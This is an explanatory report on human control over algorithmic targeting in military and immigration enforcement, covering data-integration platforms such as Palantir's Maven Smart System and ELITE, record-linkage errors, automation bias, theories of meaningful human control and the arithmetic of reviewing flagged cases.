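# Human control over algorithmic targeting in military intelligence and government enforcement

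## How government data platforms produce targets and where a person decides

Algorithmic targeting is the use of software to pick out people, places or objects for a government to act against. The action may be an air strike, an arrest, detention, or a demand that someone repay a benefit. Armed forces, immigration agencies and welfare offices all do this, often with similar software, sometimes from the same company. Officials commonly say that the software only assists and that a person makes the final decision. Whether that decision limits the software in practice depends on what the person can see, how much time they have to look, and how much has been decided before the case reaches them.

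The central software in algorithmic targeting is the data-integration platform, which joins records from many databases and sensors into one searchable view of people, places and events. An agency can use the platform to run a decision-support system, which ranks, flags or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. A target nomination proposes a person, place or object for a strike, arrest or other enforcement action.

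### Search tools, decision support and autonomous weapons

When a program only stores and searches records, the officer using it chooses whom to look up, although errors in the records still affect the results. Decision-support software can put forward names that nobody asked about. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides the work of such systems into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for instance, enemy troop movements) and recommending (proposing a course of action or nominating a target). One system may do any or all of these.

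The US National Security Agency's Skynet program is an early example of prediction about individuals. According to press accounts reviewed in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), the program ran metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network through machine-learning algorithms and gave each person a score, high for suspected terrorist couriers and low for civilians. The scores informed drone strikes, though probably as only one part of the process of identifying targets. Nadibaidze and her co-authors also warn that the word "support" presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may weaken it.

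Unlike these systems, an autonomous weapon identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain artificial intelligence, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun say the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents the attack, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The safeguard for decision support is therefore the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output.

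Changing a setting can move a system across this boundary. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Policy nonetheless relies on the boundary. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks targets for a commander. The subject here is search tools and decision-support systems, with autonomous weapons discussed mainly as a contrast.

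### From database entry to map pin

In 2021 Adam Novak, a hypothetical man, gives a public health programme his address, 14 Mill Street. In 2023 he moves across the city and tells the driver-licensing office but not the health programme. In 2025 an immigration agency with a new data-integration platform wants to find him.

The platform first takes in records. Palantir, an American company, supplies such platforms to several governments. Its guide *Introductory concepts* describes datasets that flow in from an organisation's existing sources, each with a "data lineage", a record of the inputs and processing steps that produced it. The health programme's file arrives in bulk in 2025. Suppose Novak's row now carries the date of the transfer instead of the date he gave his address. An analyst could use the lineage to trace the row back to the health programme, but would not learn from it that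 Novak had moved, because the programme's own file still holds his old address.

Next, the software has to work out which records belong to the same person. Databases often share no common identifier, such as a national number, so it compares names, birth dates and addresses. Statisticians call this entity resolution, and Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, set out four stages:

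1. Attribute alignment breaks each record into the same fields, so that "lives at 14 Mill St" becomes a house number and a street.
2. Blocking sorts records into groups, for example by sex and year of birth, and compares only records within a group. A million records form about 500 billion pairs, too many to check one by one. The price is that a mistyped birth year can put two records of one man into different groups, where the software never compares them.
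3. Record linkage decides which records within a group refer to the same person, by fixed rules or by estimated probabilities.
4. Canonicalization merges the linked records into one representative record and resolves conflicts between them.

*Generalised regression estimation given imperfectly matched auxiliary data* (2020) defines two kinds of linkage error. A false link joins records of different people, and a missed match leaves records of the same person separate. Loosening the matching rules produces more false links but fewer missed matches. Deciding whether two records match can be hard even with clean data. Binette and Steorts reproduce two entries from North Carolina's public voter file with the same full name, age, sex, race and birthplace, but different street addresses and registration numbers. Those fields alone do not show whether the entries describe two women or one woman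 who moved.

The software correctly links Novak's health record, licence record and immigration file, but introduces an error when it merges them. The licence record, from 2023, gives his new address, while the health record, dated 2025, still gives Mill Street. A rule that prefers the latest date keeps Mill Street, and the merged record no longer shows that the sources disagreed. Binette and Steorts warn that analysts who leave out the uncertainty of these stages become overconfident in their later work.

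The platform then links the merged record to others. In Palantir's system, rows of data become "objects", such as a vehicle or a customer, and the relationships between them become "links". Novak and the current tenant of 14 Mill Street each become an object linked to that address, so the tenant is now connected to a wanted man who is a stranger to them.

After the linking step, the software gives a match or prediction a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely it is to be right. One real system for immigration enforcement calculates an address score from the source of the address and the age of the data, according to 404 Media's reporting as reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The system's user guide gives examples of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100. Under a similar method, Novak's address would score high because it comes from a government source and looks recent.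 It might receive 96. That score would reflect the quality of the paperwork, but not whether anyone has recently seen Novak there or whether the agency has legal grounds to arrest him.

The screen shows a pin on Mill Street linked to a dossier with a photograph, a birth date, the address and the 96. An officer selects the pin, a supervisor approves the visit, and a team knocks on the wrong household's door.

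Finally, the platform logs each action. Palantir's *Audit logs* says the logs capture who performed an action, what it was, and when and where in the system it happened. Palantir's *Monitor audit logs* says the company engineers the log infrastructure to be append-only, so that users cannot change past entries unnoticed. Such a log could prove that the supervisor approved Novak's case at 9.14 in the morning. Because it also records which data the platform loads for each user, it could show whether the supervisor had opened the licence record first. An investigator would need other evidence to establish whether the supervisor thought about what was on the screen or had a good reason to approve.

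### Where people act

People act at six points along this path, and approval is only one of them.

| Point | What a person settles | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Which databases feed the platform | An official admits the health file without asking how old its addresses are |
| Setting thresholds | Which scores count as good enough | A manager shows officers every address above 80 |
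| Nominating | Which flagged cases go forward | An officer picks the pin and does not open the licence record |
| Approving | Whether to authorise the action | A supervisor reads a summary with one address and one score |
| Carrying out | Whether the facts on the spot fit the file | The team could establish who lives there before entering |
| Reviewing afterwards | Whether the error leads to a correction | An analyst could fix the address and the rule about dates |

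The first two choices affect every later case, and the people who make them may never see an individual file. In military work, too, much happens before a commander approves anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. The figure supports officials' claim that many people take part in a strike decision. It also means that software for intelligence analysts is used where most of the targeting work is done.

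Three common terms describe a person's position relative to the software. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Novak's supervisor is in the loop. If teams went out automatically unless the supervisor objected within the hour, the supervisor would be on the loop. These terms don't describe how well the person can judge. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that research on autonomy in weapons shows that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee high-quality involvement.

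### Errors of the software and errors of the reviewer

A false positive is a case that the software flags wrongly, such as a civilian it marks as a combatant. How many false positives a reviewer faces depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population searched that belongs to the group sought. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Both measures are easy to confuse with accuracy in the everyday sense.

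Suppose an agency searches one million people for 1,000 members of an armed group, a base rate of 0.1 per cent. The software finds 90 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 members and 9,990 other people, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is about 8 per cent. If 100,000 of the million people belonged to the group, the same software, with the same error rates, would flag 90,000 members and 9,000 others, and its precision would be about 91 per cent.

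The override rate is the share of recommendations that the human reviewer changes or rejects. It is informative only alongside an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. A reviewer with perfect knowledge would reject about 92 per cent of the flags in the first population and about 9 per cent in the second. If reviewers rejected only 9 per cent of the flags in the first population, they would approve at least 9,000 wrong names.

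Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, which means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as Novak's supervisor does. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software gave no warning, as when the platform raises no alert about the conflicting addresses and nobody looks for a conflict.

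Both errors appeared in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of dangerous medicine orders. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than they did with no software. These percentages cannot be applied to arrests or strikes, but the experiment is evidence against assuming that a person who checks software will do at least as well as a person working alone. The size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

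People can also trust software too little and reject an automated recommendation they should have followed, which is called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 to describe people choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some scholars reserve the term for cases in which the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm that may be superior. The narrower use suits targeting better, because an officer who rejects a bad lead has done the job properly. Seeing an algorithm err can trigger this aversion, although *The guarded engagement loop* notes that later studies found more varied reactions than early ones had implied.

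### The systems in dispute

Five systems recur in the public argument over human control. Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform for American military targeting that grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone video. Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to press investigations, marked individuals in Gaza as suspected militants. Gospel, also Israeli, reportedly recommended buildings and other structures as targets. ELITE is a Palantir tool that maps potential deportation targets for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. ImmigrationOS is another Palantir system for ICE. 404 Media reports that the legal group Just Futures Law is suing for records about ImmigrationOS and ELITE.

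Agencies that use such tools say that people make the decisions. The *AI Use Case Inventory* of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, states that officers "review and validate" ELITE's outputs and that these outputs are not a "principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects on individuals. Palantir has made a related case to its own staff, arguing on an internal page that 404 Media published that its work for ICE can promote "efficiency, transparency, and accountability". This position has substance, because a platform with data lineage and logs can leave a better trail than spreadsheets, and a reviewer who uses that trail can catch errors that a paper file would hide.

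Critics answer that approval has become a formality. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who receives a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian damage, and chooses from it. A human formally authorises the force, but the system has already framed the choice, and time pressure makes its recommendations hard to verify independently. On the civilian side, Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* raises the legal objection that probabilistic scores are hard to reconcile with the requirements for warrants and probable cause.

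DHS and its critics disagree partly because they define the system differently. DHS's statement covers only the language models that extract addresses from documents such as warrants, and a modest role is plausible for a system defined that narrowly. The critics mean the whole process, from the choice of databases to the pin on the map. The rest of the disagreement is factual and depends on how often reviewers check leads against evidence the software did not use, and how often they reject leads. The DHS entry gives no figure for either.

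## What would make human control meaningful: definitions and arguments

Counts of how often reviewers check or reject leads mean little without a standard for what review should achieve. The usual standard is meaningful human control, which requires that a person have enough information, time, authority and responsibility to decide the outcome, not just formally approve it. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and some writers now apply it to software that only gives advice.

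### From a slogan to a list of requirements

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry was less firm. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and said this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the law.

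Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, thought the minister's promise was too vague. Almost any weapon is under human control in a loose sense, because somebody always sets some limits on its mission. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed three requirements. The people who plan and operate an attack must have adequate information, including why a particular object was identified as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

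Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the idea of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for a UN meeting of experts. They called for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and for users who have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the setting. They also required that people be able to act and intervene in time, and that someone be accountable. They wanted control before, during and after the use of force because an operator in battle relies on what designers and trainers did earlier. They left the exact threshold for meaningful control open and expected governments to settle it politically.

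Governments have not agreed on what makes human control meaningful. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and those who use the British phrase, "meaningful human control", often don't specify what is to be controlled. UNIDIR's *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward* lists three possibilities: whole weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks. The choice matters for targeting software because an army could control a platform, in that it owns it, has tested it and can switch it off, without anyone having properly examined a given strike.

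DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, compares four definitions and finds that three of them require a person to be able to intervene. He considers that requirement too narrow and proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. Software that only advises easily meets the intervention requirement, because nothing happens until somebody acts on the advice. It is harder to ensure that the person is well informed and thinks the decision through. One of the definitions he reproduces, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, requires "active cognitive participation" and enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target.

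### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observed that policymakers and designers had adopted the principle of meaningful human control without a detailed theory of what it meant. They drew a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe agoraphobic who cannot step into the street to help a stranger fails the first requirement, because the phobia prevents him from doing what he knows is right. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for control over it.

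Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the output would have been different if the facts had been different. One example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures correctly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results on past cases therefore don't establish tracking, because software can be right for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere.

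The map pin for Adam Novak, the invented man whose old address survived a merger of records, fails this test. The officers wanted to find Novak, but the software placed the pin based on the date on a file, so it would have been on Mill Street whether or not he still lived there.

Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with a drunk driver. She cannot control the car properly when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Similarly, a manager who carelessly sets a threshold in January may be responsible for a wrongful arrest in June.

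The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a system's limits but assume that commanders will take them into account, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the system. In that situation nobody meets the condition, although everyone may have acted in good faith. In Novak's case, the engineer who wrote the rule that prefers the latest date might know that it can pass over a correct address, but assume that officers check the address. The supervisor expects to answer for the visit but has never heard of the rule.

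*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) turns tracing into practical demands for action logs, clearly assigned roles and technically literate people. The log is probably the easiest to provide, but it would not have helped Novak's supervisor understand the rule about dates.

Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions on this account and is plainly culpable. People can also disagree about whose reasons a system should track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can perfectly track reasons close to the action but fail to track more distant ones. For example, an address tool might give an officer exactly the list he asked for, everyone with a score above 80, and still send teams to people the agency cannot legally detain.

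### Extending the idea to software that advises

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that the human control apparently built into decision-support software is not enough. They say decision-makers must be in a position to assess whether the software has interpreted its data correctly, form a considered view of its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. On their account, the person serves as a fail-safe who catches failures that would otherwise go through.

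The main obstacle they identify is a shortage of time, which can be inherent in the situation or created by the organisation. Their example of an inherent shortage is nuclear early warning, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. Processing sensor data faster may not give leaders longer to think, because even a very accurate system can raise a rare false alarm, and its average accuracy does not show whether the present alarm is false. Leaders have to check, which may use up the minutes that the software saved.

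Induced shortage arises when commanders expect people to approve targets as fast as the software produces them. Amoroso and colleagues draw this case from press reports on Israeli operations in Gaza. Those reports rest largely on anonymous sources, but the same shortage could arise in any office with a long queue and a daily quota. The office could remove it by hiring more reviewers or shortening the queue, but neither would give people more time when a missile is in flight.

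People tend to judge from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, and an early suggestion pulls their later judgements towards it. Time pressure makes this worse. A list of targets is visible at once, but the evidence against a name on it may take an hour to find. Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism as well as procedure.

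Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, argues that software that only displays information leaves human judgement intact, while software that generates target profiles deprives operators of the context they need to decide whether a target is lawful. Her example is a civilian who takes part in fighting and loses legal protection only while doing so. An analyst has to know what the person is doing at the time, which a profile built from correlations may not show. The distinction is useful, but it probably matters less than whether the reviewer can see the underlying records and has time to read them. A reviewer who gets a nomination with its records and an hour to read them has more room for judgement than one who gets a screen of raw data and 20 seconds.

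### Why the final approver may not be enough

The broadest critique of human oversight comes from research on civilian government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

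Green finds fault with each approach. A rule against solely automated decisions does not apply once a person takes part, so it gives agencies a reason to add a token human reviewer. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research he reviews suggests that they do not. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The documents that ask for meaningful input do not define it, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the software and tend to override it in ways that make outcomes worse.

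His other criticism is that human oversight makes faulty software acceptable. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool that predicts which children the authorities will later remove from their homes. The county defended the tool by saying that it had few if any unintended harmful effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Such an assurance can end debate over whether the tool should exist, and it also shifts accountability from the agency and the vendor to the employee who uses the tool.

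The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this employee's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the system, even though the operator had little control over what happened. After the visit to the wrong household, an inquiry would find the supervisor's approval in the log, timed at 9.14. It could discipline the supervisor and leave the rule about dates in place.

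Amoroso and colleagues describe a seemingly opposite incentive, in which an operator who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the software. Both accounts may be right at different times. Agreeing with the software is the safe choice in daily office work, but after a public disaster investigators look for whoever signed. An official who faces both pressures has good reason to approve nearly everything and hope that no case becomes a scandal.

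Agencies also tend not to say what the person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes several roles. A person may be there to correct errors, take over when the system fails or slow the process down. Other roles concern the people affected and the public: treating someone with dignity, lending the decision legitimacy or carrying responsibility for it. These roles call for different arrangements. A person needs evidence and time to correct errors, while a name on a form may be enough to let an inquiry assign blame. DiNapoli borrows the scholars' phrase "slap a human in it" to complain that talk of the loop encourages policymakers to add a person and ignore human involvement earlier in the process.

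### The replies

People sometimes catch what software misses. Green himself cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. A local officer may know that a house changed tenants last spring, or that a suspicious pattern of phone calls belongs to a taxi dispatcher. Research on deliberately misleading inputs has also found mistakes that software makes and a human observer would not. Green's evidence is therefore a reason not to assume that review works, but it does not prove that review must fail. He would allow human review if an agency first published evidence that it works and the public then approved the plan.

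Another reply is that people can exercise control before the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that an autonomous weapon can remain under control without a person involved at that moment if commanders have properly followed NATO's targeting procedures. DiNapoli likewise treats design and testing, operation, and supervision as three modes of control, and argues that less involvement in one requires more in another. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace the term "control" with "command", partly because a chain of decisions precedes the use of a weapon. Anna Greipl, writing in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), also sees control as spread over a system's life, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after use.

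Early control works best where designers can foresee the cases. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, an American defence system that can engage incoming threats automatically, using rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance. An incoming rocket is fairly distinctive to sensors, but membership of an armed group is much harder to specify beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that Roorda assumes too much, because official procedures cannot ensure that commanders understand what the system will do.

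Defenders of the software also note that unaided people make mistakes. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. The software should therefore be compared with the same officials working without it, and an agency that never measured their performance cannot know whether the software improved it. Volume matters as well as accuracy. If analysts produced 50 names a year and were wrong about one in five, they would put 10 innocent people at risk. Software that produced 5,000 names a year with half that error rate would put 500 at risk.

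### What review can do with 10,890 flags

The hypothetical agency described earlier searches one million people for 1,000 members of an armed group. Its software produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, a precision of 8.3 per cent.

Suppose a reviewer sees only the data that the software used, cannot tell correct flags from incorrect ones, and approves 95 per cent of each. The reviewer removes about 545 people from the list, which might look like scrutiny in an annual report. Precision remains 8.3 per cent, because the reviewer removes the same proportion of members and non-members.

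A reviewer with independent evidence might reject 80 per cent of the false flags and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the correct ones. That leaves 810 members and 1,998 other people. Precision rises sharply, to about 29 per cent, but seven in ten of the approved names are still wrong. To reach 90 per cent precision while keeping the same 810 members, the reviewer would have to reject about 99 per cent of the false flags.

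At 20 seconds a case, the 10,890 flags take 60.5 hours to review, which ten people could finish in a day. At 30 minutes a case, they take 5,445 hours, and the same ten people would need 68 eight-hour days. By then some of the addresses and sightings in the files would be out of date.

The agency could also set a stricter threshold before review begins. Suppose that threshold finds only 70 per cent of the members but wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The software would then produce 1,699 flags, of which 41 per cent would be correct.

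| Arrangement | Members approved | Others approved | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0 |
| Same data, 20 seconds a case | 855 | about 9,490 | 8.3% | 60.5 |
| Independent evidence, 30 minutes a case | 810 | 1,998 | 29% | 5,445 |
| Stricter threshold, then independent evidence, 30 minutes a case | 630 | about 200 | 76% | 850 |

The stricter threshold saves more than 4,500 hours of work and means about 1,800 fewer people are wrongly approved, but the agency misses 180 more members. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't judge it. This supports the argument for earlier control, but review is still needed because without it the stricter threshold would leave 999 people wrongly on the list.

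### Five conditions that an outsider could test

The definitions and the example point to five conditions, which depend on one another, for a review whose purpose is to correct errors. Even with full authority to refuse and an hour for each file, the reviewer who approves 95 per cent of everything would not improve precision without a way to tell good flags from bad. Greipl also warns that time and other restrictions meant to make people engage critically with the output are unlikely to be sufficient, because users easily miss a wrong output that matches their own assumptions.

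1. Independent evidence: the reviewer consults something that the software did not use, such as a recent sighting or a call to the licensing office. A summary of the software's own inputs does not count.
2. Time: the hours available, divided by the number of cases, leave enough minutes for that check. An outsider can work this out from staffing and caseload figures.
3. Competence: the reviewer knows how the software typically goes wrong and what facts the action legally requires. An agency can test this by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.
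4. Authority to refuse: a refusal stops the action, and the reviewer does not pay for it through a quota, a poor appraisal or a demand for justification that approvals never face.
5. Feedback on errors: the agency finds out what happened in a sample of both approved and rejected cases, and tells the reviewers and the people who set the thresholds. If it waits for complaints, it will hear about some of the wrongful approvals and almost none of the wrongful rejections.

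## What documents show about military targeting software

An outsider testing human review in the Maven Smart System against these five conditions has to start from contracts, official statements, demonstrations and interviews. Readers can learn fairly well from these sources how the American military intends to use the software, but rarely how often it is wrong, how long people spend on a decision or how many targets they refuse.

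### From drone video to a programme of record

Project Maven began because the Pentagon had more video than people could watch. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2017 the Pentagon set up a team under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, to apply artificial intelligence to such military problems. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

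The work soon moved from analysing video to directing fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how Cukor partnered with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force that wanted the technology for its artillery. The corps developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, with a new round of development and testing every 90 days. "Maven" now refers to the wider Pentagon programme, which includes algorithms that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see and act on the results.

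In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the prototype to thousands of users in five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users by then, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

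On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which is formally approved and has its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes his memo, which puts the software at the centre of a plan to connect the military's sensors, weapons and commanders. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the armed services had not formalised training because Maven was not a programme of record, and that the new status would prompt them to organise it. If she is right, tens of thousands of people had access to the system before the services had standard training in how it goes wrong.

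By the time of the memo, the United States had been at war with Iran for nine days. CSIS says the military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an opinion article by Brian Hudson (2026), says it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Neither figure measures how much the software contributed to each strike. "Helping" could mean finding a target nobody knew about, or displaying an air base that had been on American maps for decades.

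A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. People may have had much longer for each target, because many teams could work at once and planners may have chosen some targets before the war. To have someone check every target afresh, the military would have needed to organise enough review to keep up with that rate.

Public reports do not show whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, but use of the system has continued to spread. The Marine Corps has opened accounts to personnel at every level. *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, reports that on 13 November the Pentagon gave the office responsible for the system a new name, the Super Intelligence Office. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for the system and a companion battle-management platform in the 2027 financial year, but in November the government was still running on stopgap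 funding.

Palantir has also had to change the software's language functions, which ran on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Users who had learned where Claude tended to make mistakes would have to learn where its successor does.

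### What the operator sees and does

CSIS describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations. Probasco describes the Scarlet Dragon exercises but leaves out operational details because the military still uses the system. Together, the two accounts cover most of the steps from sensor to strike.

Maven takes in drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. One map shows operators the feeds that their role and security clearance allow, and they can choose which algorithms to run on the data. Before Maven, analysts had to compare several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts.

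**Object detection.** Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst has to review and confirm the label, which CSIS calls quick and straightforward. A quick review may be enough for a tank in open country, but an image of a roof may not show what people use the building for. Operators can also switch algorithms off at this stage. Probasco reports that some did so when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, and that soldiers noticed one algorithm performing worse as the weather changed.

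**Fusion with other intelligence.** The operator can compare a detection with other sources, such as radar or intercepted signals. With a language model, the operator can also type a question and read a summary or a proposed course of action. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. The operator still has to judge whether the sources support one another. If two reports both derive from the same old database entry, their agreement adds no evidence, and a summary may not reveal their shared origin.

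**Target nomination.** The user selects a detected object and nominates it as a target. The map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, which protects them only if the underlying list is up to date. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practise filtering potential targets down to those that are lawful and valid, which should exclude civilian buildings, and then ranking them. CSIS's description of the demonstrations goes straight from selecting a target to comparing weapons, so it doesn't show what evidence about the target the soldier consults.

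**Matching weapons to targets.** An algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and chooses one. These steps concern how to hit the target, so a good match is not evidence that the target is correct.

The software sends a request up the chain of command, and someone with authority has to approve it before the strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that users could now identify a target and act on it in one system. They had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine. General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne said in 2024 that a digital "target pass", which sends the target to the unit that will fire, took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNet. It is unclear whether his figure includes any time for a person to review the target.

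**Damage assessment.** The user watches the site through the same sensors, and analysts examine the damage and can store their findings in the platform. If they check only whether the weapon destroyed the object, a precise strike on the wrong building counts as a success.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco's study, which reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell handled urgent targets and is widely viewed as the most efficient in American military history.

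Probasco's research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and observed one exercise. The passage comparing the two cells does not define "performance" or give the number of targets or errors for either. "Performance" probably refers to speed and volume, since the corps' commander judged the project by targeting efficiency.

The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, while the corps' exercises progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. An exercise is a good place to count mistakes because the organisers know what each target is. The project also hired a company to test the software continuously, so the Pentagon probably has accuracy figures for at least some of the algorithms. IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports that Maven classifies targets correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against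 84 per cent for experienced analysts. It doesn't say who measured this, when or on what images, so the comparison deserves little weight.

Palantir's staff have since made broader claims. Chad Wahlquist, a Palantir architect, told The Register in March 2026 that targeting would normally take 2,000 intelligence officers and "now that's 20", as quoted in *Integrated AI*. In October Sankar said that one person could do in four hours what had taken 50 people two weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Assuming 40-hour weeks, he was claiming a thousandfold saving in labour, ten times the staff reduction that Probasco reported. Nobody can tell whether the work was equally good without knowing which tasks he meant and how often each method produced a wrong answer.

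Saving labour could improve review. Cukor has said that before they had such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If they spent the time saved on checking targets, each one would get far more attention.

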